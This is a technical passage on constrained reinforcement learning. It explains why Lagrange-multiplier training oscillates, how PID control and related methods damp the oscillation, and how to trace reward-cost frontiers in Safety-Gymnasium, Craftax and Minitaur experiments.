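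A single critic could predict r − λc directly, but its predictions would be out of date whenever λ changed, so Stooke and colleagues used separate critics for reward and cost. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same combined advantage with measured power as the cost, so that λ settles at the penalty weight that meets the power budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the method because it needs few changes to an ordinary PPO program, but warns that it can oscillate.

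### Why deep training oscillates

Convergence proofs for these methods usually assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each new λ. Stooke and colleagues point out that the learner may therefore go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Users want the constraint met within a limited number of batches, so they raise λ faster than the proofs allow.

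As in the monitoring problem, the policy then lags behind the multiplier, which keeps growing. By the time the cost has fallen to the limit, λ is too high and the cost continues to fall. The multiplier comes down only as slack accumulates, and by then the robot has become overcautious. Eventually λ is low enough for the robot to take risks again, but it keeps falling and soon becomes too low.

Noise makes this worse. Each batch in Stooke and colleagues' experiments had 128 steps from each of 104 parallel simulations, so only about 13 episodes ended per batch. Because the hazards are in random places, the average cost of 13 episodes varies considerably even if the policy stays the same, and the dual update adds these errors to λ. The right value of λ also changes during training, because a robot that gets better at reaching goals has more opportunities to hit hazards.

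A large λ also makes the gradient larger. At λ = 50, the cost part is 50 times as large as at λ = 1, so a learning rate that worked early in training may be far too high. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) compared two learning rates for training a simulated car with λ held fixed. The higher rate, 0.0006, worked better at λ = 1, and the lower rate, 0.0003, worked better at λ = 5.

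### The dual update as integral control

Stooke and colleagues treated this as a control engineering problem. A controller, such as a thermostat, measures how far a quantity is from its target and adjusts an input to correct the error. Here the quantity is the cost, the target is the limit and the input is λ. Apart from the clipping at zero, the ordinary dual update sets λ to K_I times the sum of all past violations, which engineers call integral control.

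Integral control explains the timing of the swings. λ rises fastest when the cost is furthest above the limit and stops rising when the cost returns to the limit. λ therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree shift in their training curves and recognised it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

A simplified model shows what determines the size of the swings. Suppose a single number, the cost c, describes the policy, and learning moves c in the direction that raises the Lagrangian. Let the best J1 at cost c have constant curvature −a. Then

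dc/dt = J1′(c) − λ and dλ/dt = K_I(c − d).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives, for the violation e = c − d,

e″ + a e′ + K_I e = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with *a* as the friction. Stooke and colleagues derive the many-parameter version, building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. In the simplified model, the friction comes from the curvature of the front. Where the front is straight, *a* is zero and the oscillations never die out. The front in the three-action example consists entirely of straight segments.

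Without damping, a cycle lasts 2π/√K_I. Dividing K_I by 100 makes each cycle ten times as long, and a swing that crosses the limit at the same speed overshoots it by ten times as much. The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change slowly, which makes violations longer and larger.

### Proportional and derivative terms

The remedy was PID control, a standard method in industry that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. After each batch, the method of Stooke and colleagues computes

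- the violation, Δ = Ĉ − d, which equals ε − Ĵ2,
- the running sum, I ← max(0, I + Δ),
- the recent rise in cost, D = max(0, Ĉ − Ĉ_previous),

and sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D). With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary dual update.

The proportional term K_P Δ depends only on the present violation, so it disappears as soon as the violation does. Suppose the limit is 50, K_I is 0.001, K_P is 0.05, and the cost has been 70 for 50 batches. The running sum is 1,000, so the integral and proportional parts of λ are both 1. If the cost now drops to 30, the proportional part becomes −1 and λ falls to zero immediately. Under the ordinary update, λ would still be 0.98 and would take another 49 batches at a cost of 30 to reach zero. In the spring equation, the proportional term raises the friction from a to a + K_P, so it damps the swings even where the frontier is straight.

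The integral term is still necessary. With only a proportional term, λ would be zero whenever the cost was exactly at the limit, so the cost would rise above the limit and settle where the violation produced a large enough penalty to stop it.

The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing but still below the limit, which can prevent an overshoot. It doesn't respond to falling costs, so it doesn't hold back improvement. The difference between two noisy averages is even noisier than the averages themselves, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed this term and compared batches 15 updates apart. They also smoothed the proportional term.

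Stooke and colleagues divided the Lagrangian by 1 + λ to keep the gradient's size steady. Reward then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1. At λ = 1 the weights are equal, and at λ = 99 they are 0.01 and 0.99. The division doesn't change which policy is best at a given λ. They also used it with the ordinary multiplier update in their comparisons, so inflated gradients can't explain the oscillations there.

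### What the 2020 experiments found

The ordinary update made the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most Safety Gym tasks. In DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues trained with K_I = 0.01 at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, which amounts to a small sweep. Cost and reward both swung under the ordinary update, and adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the swings. They plotted single runs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

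They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50. As the spring model predicts, a larger K_I made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but the robot also earned less reward. Results from DoggoButton1 suggested why. At K_I = 0.1, the multiplier λ jumped between extremes from batch to batch, so the robot spent much of its training learning only to avoid hazards or only to reach goals. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the robot could learn both at once.

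Proportional control made training much less sensitive to the choice of K_I. In DoggoGoal2, it reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed high for K_I below 0.1, so the usable range spanned about three orders of magnitude. Stooke and colleagues also summed the violations over all of training in four tasks, with four runs per setting. The proportional term lowered this total in all four tasks for K_I below 0.1, but above that the integral term dominated.

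The total measures safety while the robot is learning. Someone tracing a frontier in a simulator needs only the final policies, so the steadier λ and the higher final rewards matter more than the total.

The right gains also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the correct λ by 10, so K_P, K_I and K_D must grow by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. In PointGoal1, training then went almost identically with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. However, with this change, the slope of the frontier (reward gained per unit of additional cost) is λ times that ratio, not λ alone.

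### How well PID control has held up

PID control has since become a standard baseline, but newer work is less positive about its robustness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, compared PID control with the ordinary update and with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their ADRC method estimates the combined effect of noise and policy changes on the cost and adjusts λ to compensate. It also moves the target smoothly from the initial cost to the limit instead of imposing the limit at once. The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost was over the limit, with the variation between runs. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO, and DDPG learns from stored experience.

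| Learner and task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 ± 19 | 62 ± 11 | 42 ± 15 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 ± 19 | 72 ± 25 | 47 ± 22 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 ± 7 | 45 ± 3 | 29 ± 4 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 ± 23 | 49 ± 15 | 34 ± 8 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 ± 9 | 72 ± 4 | 68 ± 6 |

PID helped in four of these five cases, but the cost still exceeded the limit for much of training. ADRC did better but still depended on its settings. With PPO in RacecarGoal, changing one of ADRC's gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 per cent, though PID's rate was higher still, at 79 per cent. Any cost below the limit counts as a success in the violation rate, but a policy far below the limit is also a miss for tracing a frontier, because it has probably given up reward unnecessarily.

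Tuning is harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Tracing a two-objective frontier needs only one constraint, but the sweep has to work at many values of that constraint's limit, and gains that suit one value may not suit the next. A later case compares update rules on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

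### Adapting the learning rate

Chen and colleagues kept PID control for the multiplier and changed the policy's learning rate. In their analysis, the bound on how fast the Lagrangian's gradient can change grows linearly with λ, and the best step size for one of their two error bounds is inversely proportional to it. In practice they set the learning rate to H1/(λ + H2), or to a version with the denominator squared. With H1 = 0.001 and H2 = 3, the first rule lowers the learning rate from 0.00033 at λ = 0 to 0.000125 at λ = 5. For a plain gradient step, dividing the Lagrangian by 1 + λ has the same effect as the first rule with H2 = 1.

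In two of four tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a similar benchmark, the adaptive rates beat every constant rate, and in the other two they matched the best constant rate. They were also less sensitive to tuning. In one of the tasks, with a cost limit of 10, Chen and colleagues multiplied the rates by factors from 0.2 to 4. Over all settings, constant rates had an average reward of 514 with a standard deviation of 41. The two adaptive rules had average rewards of 529 and 531, with standard deviations of 16 and 15. The average cost was 9.0 for constant rates and 11.0 and 9.9 for the adaptive rules, so part of the extra reward came from using more of the cost limit or exceeding it.

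### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian subtracts an additional penalty, (β/2)Δ², when the violation Δ is positive. The gradient of this penalty is βΔ times the gradient of the cost, so the policy is updated as if the multiplier were λ + βΔ, where βΔ acts as a proportional term. *SPPID* (2026) proves that, for general constrained optimisation, PID control of the multiplier corresponds to searching for a saddle point of an augmented Lagrangian, and that the proportional term supplies the augmentation.

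*PPO-EAL* (2026) combines this penalty with PPO and also adds k_d times the latest change in cost to each dual update. As long as λ isn't clipped at zero, this addition acts as another proportional term, because λ accumulates its updates and successive changes in cost add up to the current cost minus the initial one. Ding, Gao and colleagues describe it as a derivative term.

They tested the method on simulated robots with limits on how often joints may exceed set positions, speeds or torques. On a walking robot with three such limits, the method and plain PPO-Lagrangian both met all three and earned rewards of 27.6 and 27.1 respectively. The difference was much larger in a reaching task, 33.7 against 18.7, but PPO without constraints earned only 18.5. An unconstrained learner that finds the true maximum can't do worse than a constrained one, so at least part of that difference came from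 poor optimisation.

The penalty β also needs tuning. The walking robot stayed within its limits with β up to 20 times the default, but violated some of them at larger values. Ding, Gao and colleagues suggest that a very large penalty amplifies noise and brings the oscillation back. When they varied only the limits, as in a sweep, they found occasional violations at the strictest levels.

### Doing without a multiplier

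The epigraph form, which Kitamura and colleagues used for robust problems, replaces the multiplier with a target z for J1. An inner problem looks for the policy that maximises

min(J2 − ε, J1 − z),

and an outer loop raises z as long as this maximum is at least zero. The highest such z is the best constrained value of J1.

In the three-action example at ε = 7, the highest z is 4.8. Always playing B scores min(−2, 3.2) = −2, always playing C scores min(3, −4.8) = −4.8, and the required 60:40 mixture scores 0. Only the mixture maximises this minimum, whereas all three policies maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. However, as with IPRO's Chebyshev function, ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise the minimum directly.

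*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by taking the smaller of two estimates at each time step. The agents are trained in teams, for example eight that have to pass through a narrow corridor from both ends. J1 is a bonus for exploring, J2 is the team's return on its task, and the constraint is that J2 must not fall below the return of a reference policy, such as the previous policy.

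Son and colleagues compared the epigraph method with a Lagrangian version, starting from λ = 0.2 or λ = 1, and with fixed weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 1 on the exploration bonus, using five runs with different random seeds. Of the fixed weights, only 0.1 worked well in the corridor. The Lagrangian version needed the higher starting value to keep the agents coordinated. The epigraph method was competitive in all tasks, but it took about 1.7 times as long to train as the standard algorithm it builds on. It also requires choosing how fast the target rises, which they set between 0.1 and 0.7 depending on the task.

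This is good evidence against a badly initialised multiplier, but it doesn't show that the epigraph form beats a well-tuned one, because the comparison didn't include a PID-controlled multiplier. The constraint level also changes with the reference policy, so the experiments don't trace a frontier.

Another alternative is to update the multiplier within an episode. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) did this in a simulated radio network with budgets for energy and for switching between stations. The multipliers rose at every time step with the budget used so far, and this brought the policy close to its final performance after a single training episode. With tight budgets the multipliers initially rose too late, and rescaling them largely closed the gap to episode-level multipliers. The Minitaur case covers multipliers that depend on the state.

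### What oscillation does to a sweep

A sweep trains one policy per cost limit and usually keeps the final policy from each run. If the runs oscillate, each may stop at a different point in its cycle. Suppose the best reward at cost c is 2√c, and each run stays on this frontier while its cost swings by up to 40 around its limit.

| Cost limit | Cost at the end | Reward at the end | Best reward at the limit |
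|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 70 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 150 | 185 | 27.2 | 24.5 |
| 200 | 165 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

The reward goes down, up and down again when plotted against the cost limit. Loosening the limit can't lower the best achievable reward, so a drop proves that at least one run missed its optimum or its requested level. All four points lie on the true frontier when plotted against the achieved cost, in the order 70, 85, 165, 185. A frontier plot should therefore show the achieved J2, and a separate table can show how far each run was from its requested level. In real training, some policies will also lie below the frontier because the learner has not yet adapted to the current λ.

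The last training batch contains too few episodes to measure the achieved cost reliably, so it is better to freeze the policy and run it for many new ones. New episodes are also better for choosing among several saved policies, since the best training figures may be due to chance.

Averages over late training are more stable than final values. Ding, Gao and colleagues limited their walking robot to 5 torque violations per 100,000 samples. Their method ended at 1.0 but averaged 3.6 over the last 100 training steps, while PPO-Lagrangian ended at 2.9 and averaged 4.3. Their method had about a third as many violations as PPO-Lagrangian by final value, but the averages are much closer.

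The averaging window should cover several full cycles. In the invented example, where the cost swings 40 above and below its mean, averaging over only the upper half of a cycle would put the cost about 25 too high. The late average also describes a policy chosen at random from that part of training, not any single policy. If a run with a limit of 100 spends half its time at a cost of 60 and half at 140, its average reward is 19.6, slightly below the 20 that a steady policy at the limit could earn.

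An average cost near the limit does not show that training went well. If λ ends at its starting value and was never clipped, the average cost equals the limit exactly, even if the policies are poor, as in the three-action example. One has to judge the policies by their reward, ideally against other runs at the same limit.

Running several seeds at each cost limit helps show how much of the difference between two limits is real and how much is random variation. Chen and colleagues measured a cost of 12.5 ± 11 over five runs at a limit of 10 with one of their constant learning rates. With that much variation, five runs at a limit of 10 could easily have a higher average cost than five at a limit of 15, so it would be better to sweep fewer limits with more runs at each.

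The history of λ helps distinguish oscillation from an infeasible cost limit. In an oscillating run, the cost repeatedly crosses the limit, and λ rises and falls with it. If no policy can meet the limit, the cost levels off above it while λ keeps growing or stays at its cap. Stuck training looks the same as an infeasible limit, so it is worth trying a new run with a different seed or a more cautious starting policy before dropping the limit from the sweep.

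## Eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks: measured frontiers and missed cost limits

A sweep of cost limits shows what each training run achieved, but not how much reward a better learner could have earned at the same cost. For the three-action example, we could compare any result with the exact frontier. Nobody can compute the exact frontier for a simulated robot, so *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by training thousands of policies, then tests how closely three methods meet chosen cost limits. The first version covered four tasks, and the March 2026 version covers eight.

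### Building the frontiers from fixed weights

The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the four navigation tasks, a Point robot drives in circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, and it incurs a cost for entering forbidden areas or touching certain objects. In the four velocity tasks, the simulated bodies Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant must move forward as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. An episode's cost in these velocity tasks can reach about 1,000.

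For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They used ten random seeds per value and 35 million time steps per run. They averaged return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training and over the seeds, smoothed the results and plotted return against cost. Because λ stays fixed within each run, the experiment is a sweep of weights.

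The sweep used 2,000 of the study's 2,480 runs, and the other 480 tested cost limits. One run needs about 23 core-hours, so the whole study took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core processor.

All the runs used the gradient rescaling of Stooke and colleagues, which makes λ comparable between tasks but lets the true weight on cost change during training. After rescaling, the cost gradient is λ times as long as the reward gradient. The two can cancel only if they are equally long, so with exact gradients the policy could settle at a compromise only if λ were 1. Real gradient estimates are very noisy, which probably keeps the true weight steady enough for other values of λ to give intermediate costs.

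### Steep and flat stretches

Spoor and colleagues highlight three shapes:

- In PointCircle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and fairly flat beyond it.
- In PointButton, the slope is nearly the same everywhere.
- In HopperVelocity, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 in PointCircle therefore reduces return far more than lowering it from 110 to 100. Spoor and colleagues conclude that how restrictive a limit is depends on the slope as well as the number. They advise testing algorithms at limits from both steep and flat stretches. The table gives their recommended limits and the λ at which the smoothed cost curve crosses each of the two limits they tested, which were 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity.

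| Task | λ at the stricter limit | λ at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 1.07 | 0.80 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal | 4.67 | 2.31 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton | 7.95 | 4.33 | 50, 150 |
| PointPush | 2.24 | 0.73 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 | 5, 400 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 | 5, 400 |

Many experiments use one limit for every task. The example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the SafePO library's documentation, sets it to 25. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which used a limit of 20 for every task, PPO-Lagrangian got a reward of 23.5 in Goal but only 1.8 in Push and 2.6 in Button. The three other methods also ended near zero in Push and Button, so a comparison at that limit can't show which method is better.

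Frontier slopes can be compared only within a task. Spoor and colleagues found steeper frontiers in the velocity tasks and describe the cost limits there as more restrictive, but they also attribute the steepness to the scales of return and cost.

The measured shape of the frontier also depends on the learning algorithm. Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with SAC, which learns from stored experience, in a small test on PointCircle with 15 values of λ and five seeds. SAC's frontier had a different shape and offered less return than PPO's for the same cost.

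### Three methods, two limits per task

The test of cost limits compares three methods. The first trains with the fixed λ from the table above, the second uses the ordinary dual update, which Spoor and colleagues call the gradient update, and the third uses PID control of the multiplier. The next table shows the average cost over ten seeds for one navigation task and all four velocity tasks.

| Task | Cost limit | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PID |
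|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 428.9 | 357.8 | 347.5 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410.2 | 381.7 | 417.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 283.8 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
| Ant | 400 | 506.3 | 323.5 | 376.7 |

Spoor and colleagues count a method as best if it has the highest return among those whose average cost is within the limit. By this criterion, the gradient update wins four of the eight velocity comparisons, PID control three and the fixed multiplier one. No method met the limit of 25 in PointGoal, so that comparison has no winner. The best method varies between tasks and between limits in the same task. In Hopper, for example, the gradient update wins at a limit of 25 and PID control wins at 400.

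Some of these wins are by margins well below the standard deviation. In Ant at a limit of 400, the gradient update earned 2,727 with a standard deviation of 1,055, and PID control 2,204 with a standard deviation of 4,392. A method that meets a limit on average may still produce individual runs that exceed it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

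PID control may have done poorly in PointGoal because of its settings. Spoor and colleagues used one configuration, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. A run has 1,750 rounds of data collection, and λ starts at 1. A limit of 10 requires λ to reach about 4.7. If λ changes once per round, violations must average about 21 over the whole run for the integral term to raise λ that far. The PID runs ended with a violation of 17.5, so λ may have risen too slowly. The gradient update's step size was 350 times as large as K_I.

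Even after considerable tuning, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update on its tasks. This independently supports the finding that neither update rule is better in general.

### Signs that the estimated frontiers lie too low

In Ant, loosening the limit from 25 to 400 lowered the return from 3,387 to 2,727 with the gradient update and from 3,332 to 2,204 with PID control. Return never falls along the true frontier as the limit loosens, so at least some of the runs at the looser limit must have ended below the frontier.

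Hopper's steep-flat-steep frontier is suspicious for a similar reason. If runs can be split at random between policies, a true frontier is concave and can't fall below the straight line between any two of them. The gradient update reached a return of 1,683 at a cost of 25 when the limit was 25, and the same return at a cost of 358 when the limit was 400. The fixed multiplier reached 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using the gradient update's low-cost policy in 18 per cent of runs and the fixed multiplier's policy in the rest would give the same average cost of 358, but a return of about 1,930.

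Exactly optimizing a weighted sum would skip the sagging stretch, so the stretch must come from imperfect training, smoothing or the changing weight on cost. Smoothing may also explain the small parts of the Hopper and PointPush curves where return rises with λ, as Spoor and colleagues suggest.

The frontier for networks of one fixed kind may have real dents, because such networks can't represent every random mixture of policies. Weighting the objectives would miss those dents too, and the plots would not show it. The curves are therefore most useful as a record of what PPO achieved with this budget. A later run above a curve has improved on that training, but even a run that matches it may be far from optimal.

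### Weights and violation limits in Craftax

In the Craftax study of August 2026, Singh and colleagues ran both kinds of sweep on the same tasks. They trained agents under three separate rules: no killing harmless creatures, no harvesting more than eight units of wood per episode, and no killing hostile creatures more than five tiles away. They used five weights from 0.1 to 10 and the four limits given earlier, with three seeds and a billion time steps per run.

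There was no trade-off under the third rule, since even the unconstrained agent broke it only about 14 times per million steps. Under the first rule, the unconstrained agent scored 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes, while agents with the strongest weights scored about 31 and killed almost no harmless creatures. Between these extremes, the two sweeps traced the same frontier of average score against average violations.

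The limits covered that frontier less well than the weights did. The agent with the strictest limit in the sweep, 0.5, already scored 34.3, so more than half of the difference between 31 and 37.1 lies below that limit. The unconstrained agent already met the loose limits, so the multiplier stayed near zero and these runs repeated the unconstrained result. Limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have used the same computation better. Following the advice to look at the slope can prevent this kind of mistake.

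Moderate averages concealed bad episodes under the first rule, and this was more pronounced under the wood rule. Singh and colleagues compared a Lagrangian agent with an agent trained to commit at most one violation in every episode. Both scored about 34.5, but the Lagrangian agent exceeded one violation in 55 per cent of episodes, compared with 10 per cent for the other agent. In the worst tenth of episodes, the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73 violations and the other agent 1.14.

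These comparisons match agents by score, not by limit, so the Lagrangian agent may have trained with a limit above one. The results for the first rule need similar caution. The agent with a weight of 0.1 committed more than one violation in 13.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.3 per cent for the Lagrangian agent with a limit of 0.5. But the weighted agent also committed nearly twice as many violations per step, so part of its longer tail reflects a higher average.

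The agent with a budget for each episode can also observe its score and violations so far, which might have explained its advantage. Singh and colleagues gave a weighted-sum agent the same information, and its worst episodes hardly changed. They attribute the advantage to the training objective.

Safety Gym results show the same problem. On the Car Goal task, *Saute RL* reports an average cost of 13.7 for PID-Lagrangian training, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 48 or more and the worst hundredth 83 or more. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, had an average cost of 0.2 and no cost in at least 99 per cent of episodes. Its reward was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for PID-Lagrangian training.

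Whether this matters depends on the constraint. Singh and colleagues say a limit on the average is enough for power or bandwidth, where overuse in one episode can be offset in another. Harm to a living creature can't be offset, so a frontier plot for a constraint on harm needs a second measure beside J2. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses two: the share of episodes with no cost, and the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero.

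### Learning the front before fixing the limit

Choosing a limit from a steep or flat stretch requires knowing the frontier's shape, which nobody knows before training. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a robot's actuator effort, where any limit is a guess because it is hard to predict how much effort a task will need.

One remedy is to choose a cost with natural units. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) use costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so a video game designer can ask for a character that stays off lava 99 per cent of the time. This makes the limit meaningful, but the designer still can't tell from it how much return the agent will lose by meeting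 it.

*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) treats the reward and the costs as separate objectives and learns which preference between them meets the constraint. Ordinary Lagrangian training is one case of this framework. Another is an algorithm that learns a set of policies, for users who don't yet know the exact cost limit.

Once a set of policies exists, finding the one for a given limit requires no further training. The user discards every policy whose cost is too high and takes the highest return among the rest. The six Walker2d results from the study by Spoor and colleagues can serve as an example, if we treat each average as one policy:

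| Cost | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 381.7 | 410.2 | 417.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 2,669 | 3,128 | 3,132 | 3,400 | 4,334 | 4,089 |

If the cost limit is 25, the policy to use is the one with a return of 3,128. If the limit is 100, the best single policy has a return of 3,132 and a cost of 29.8, which leaves 70 units unused. Using that policy in 82 per cent of episodes, chosen at random, and the policy with a cost of 410.2 in the rest raises the average return to about 3,350 and keeps the average cost just under 100. This mixture would not work if the limit applied to each episode instead of the average, so filling the gap between the two policies would then require a new training run.

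This procedure works because the cost is one of the two objectives, but it can fail if safety is a separate requirement. Suppose a robot has a front for speed and energy and must also avoid collisions. Policy P has returns of 8 and 5 with no collisions, and policy Q has returns of 9 and 6 with three collisions per run. Q dominates P, so only Q is on the front. Removing Q for its collisions leaves the front empty, even though P is safe. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify this problem and therefore define the front over safe policies only.

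Their algorithm PF-CSTRL fixes the safety limits at the start but postpones the choice of preference among the remaining objectives. After exploring the environment once, it can compute a safe policy for any such preference. With high probability, every policy it executes while exploring is safe. This guarantee requires a known policy that strictly meets the limits, along with that policy's costs. The error bound is proportional to 1/√T + 1/√K, where T is the number of exploration episodes and K the number of planning iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many of both. The proof covers finite problems with a fixed number of steps.

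### Weights or levels

A training run takes about as much computation with a fixed multiplier as with an adaptive one, so training with ten weights takes about as much as training with ten levels. The two methods differ in computation when the user wants a policy for one particular limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from image classification in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a penalty weight that came within one percentage point of this target took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach it in one.

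Roy and colleagues found that suitable weights became harder to find as they added constraints. They trained a game character to reach a goal, trying seven weights for each constraint. With one constraint, to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, all seven weights satisfied it and many gave good returns. With a second, to keep off lava, only two of the 49 combinations produced policies that met both constraints and reached the goal well. With a third, none of the 343 combinations met all three and reached the goal well. Setting levels instead of weights is therefore likely to help much less with two objectives than with four.

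Lagrangian training also worked poorly with many constraints. When Roy and colleagues imposed five at once, the agent satisfied them but stopped trying to reach the goal. It recovered only after they added success at the main task as another constraint.

Levels give better control over spacing. In Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, roughly doubling λ cuts the cost from 400 to 25. Only four of the 25 weights fall in that range in each task, and the rest fall at the two ends of the frontier. Levels of 25, 100, 200, 300 and 400 would target the middle directly. However, Craftax shows that evenly spaced or doubling levels can miss a steep end of the frontier that a few strong weights reach easily.

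Fixed multipliers were also less reliable at meeting a limit. Across the four velocity tasks, average cost differed from a limit of 25 by a mean of 21 with a fixed multiplier, 2 with the gradient update and 5 with PID control. For a limit of 400, the mean differences were 65, 55 and 27. Spoor and colleagues chose each fixed multiplier from a curve based on 250 runs, whereas the adaptive methods had no such information.

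Unlike a fixed multiplier, an adaptive one can correct for differences between runs. In HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, runs with a fixed multiplier had a mean cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428, so some probably ended near one end of the frontier and others near the opposite end. The standard deviation with PID control was 62.

In the first version of Spoor and colleagues' paper, with a cost limit of 25, the gradient update matched the return of the best fixed multiplier in PointCircle and PointGoal and beat it in PointButton and PointPush. They attribute this to training going very differently with the adaptive λ, which started at 0.001 and so let the robot learn the task before the penalty became large.

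Ramirez and colleagues give a small problem that no fixed weight can solve. The goal is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1, and the solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalised objective cos x + c sin x is concave for every weight c ≥ 0, so its minimum is always at 0 or π/2. A multiplier with proportional and integral terms found the right x at every ε they tested, as long as the proportional term was large enough. The problem does not allow randomising between the two endpoints, so it resembles reinforcement learning with deterministic policies.

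They also argue that explicit limits make accountability easier, because anyone can check whether the model meets a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept that weights may be more suitable for soft preferences.

Infeasible limits, which weighted sums avoid, can also destabilise training. Roy and colleagues trained an agent for 7.5 million steps under the impossible constraint of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one. The ordinary multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Converting the multipliers into weights that add up to 1 kept training stable. A sweep over limits that may be infeasible needs similar protection, or a separate training run from a fresh network for each limit.

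For a new task, it makes sense to start with an unconstrained run and runs at a few widely spaced weights. These show the range of achievable costs and roughly where the frontier is steep, so the remaining runs can use cost limits in the steep parts.

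## The Minitaur robot: one policy trained for a range of speed levels

Every level in the Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium sweeps needed its own training run. A level-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the constraint level as an input and training on many levels at once. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) compared both approaches on a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that had to walk at or above a given speed using as little power as possible.

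### Lower bounds on task success

Policies trained only for reward often switch their motors between extremes many times a second, which engineers call bang-bang control. It can be optimal in a simulator, but it wastes energy and wears out a real robot. The usual remedy is to subtract a weighted penalty for effort from the reward. Bohez and colleagues instead require a minimum level of success at the task and minimise effort. For the Minitaur, J1 is the negative of the motors' power, J2 is the forward speed, ε is the minimum speed, and λ is the weight on speed relative to power, in watts per metre per second.

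An untrained robot can't meet a minimum speed, although it can usually meet a limit on harm by standing still. The speed requirement therefore rules out methods that start from a policy satisfying the constraint and satisfy it throughout training. Training with a Lagrange multiplier can start from a policy that violates the constraint.

Bohez and colleagues first tried the idea on three standard simulated tasks. The reward is at most 1 per step, and they required at least 0.9. The table gives the average reward and control effort in the second half of each episode, after the agent has swung the pole up or got to its feet.

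| Task | Constrained | Reward only | Standard reward with an effort term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.998, 0.013 | 1.000, 1.459 | 0.998, 0.074 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.998, 4.5 | 0.993, 37.3 | 0.999, 27.0 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.903, 21.6 | 0.984, 26.8 | 0.990, 29.4 |

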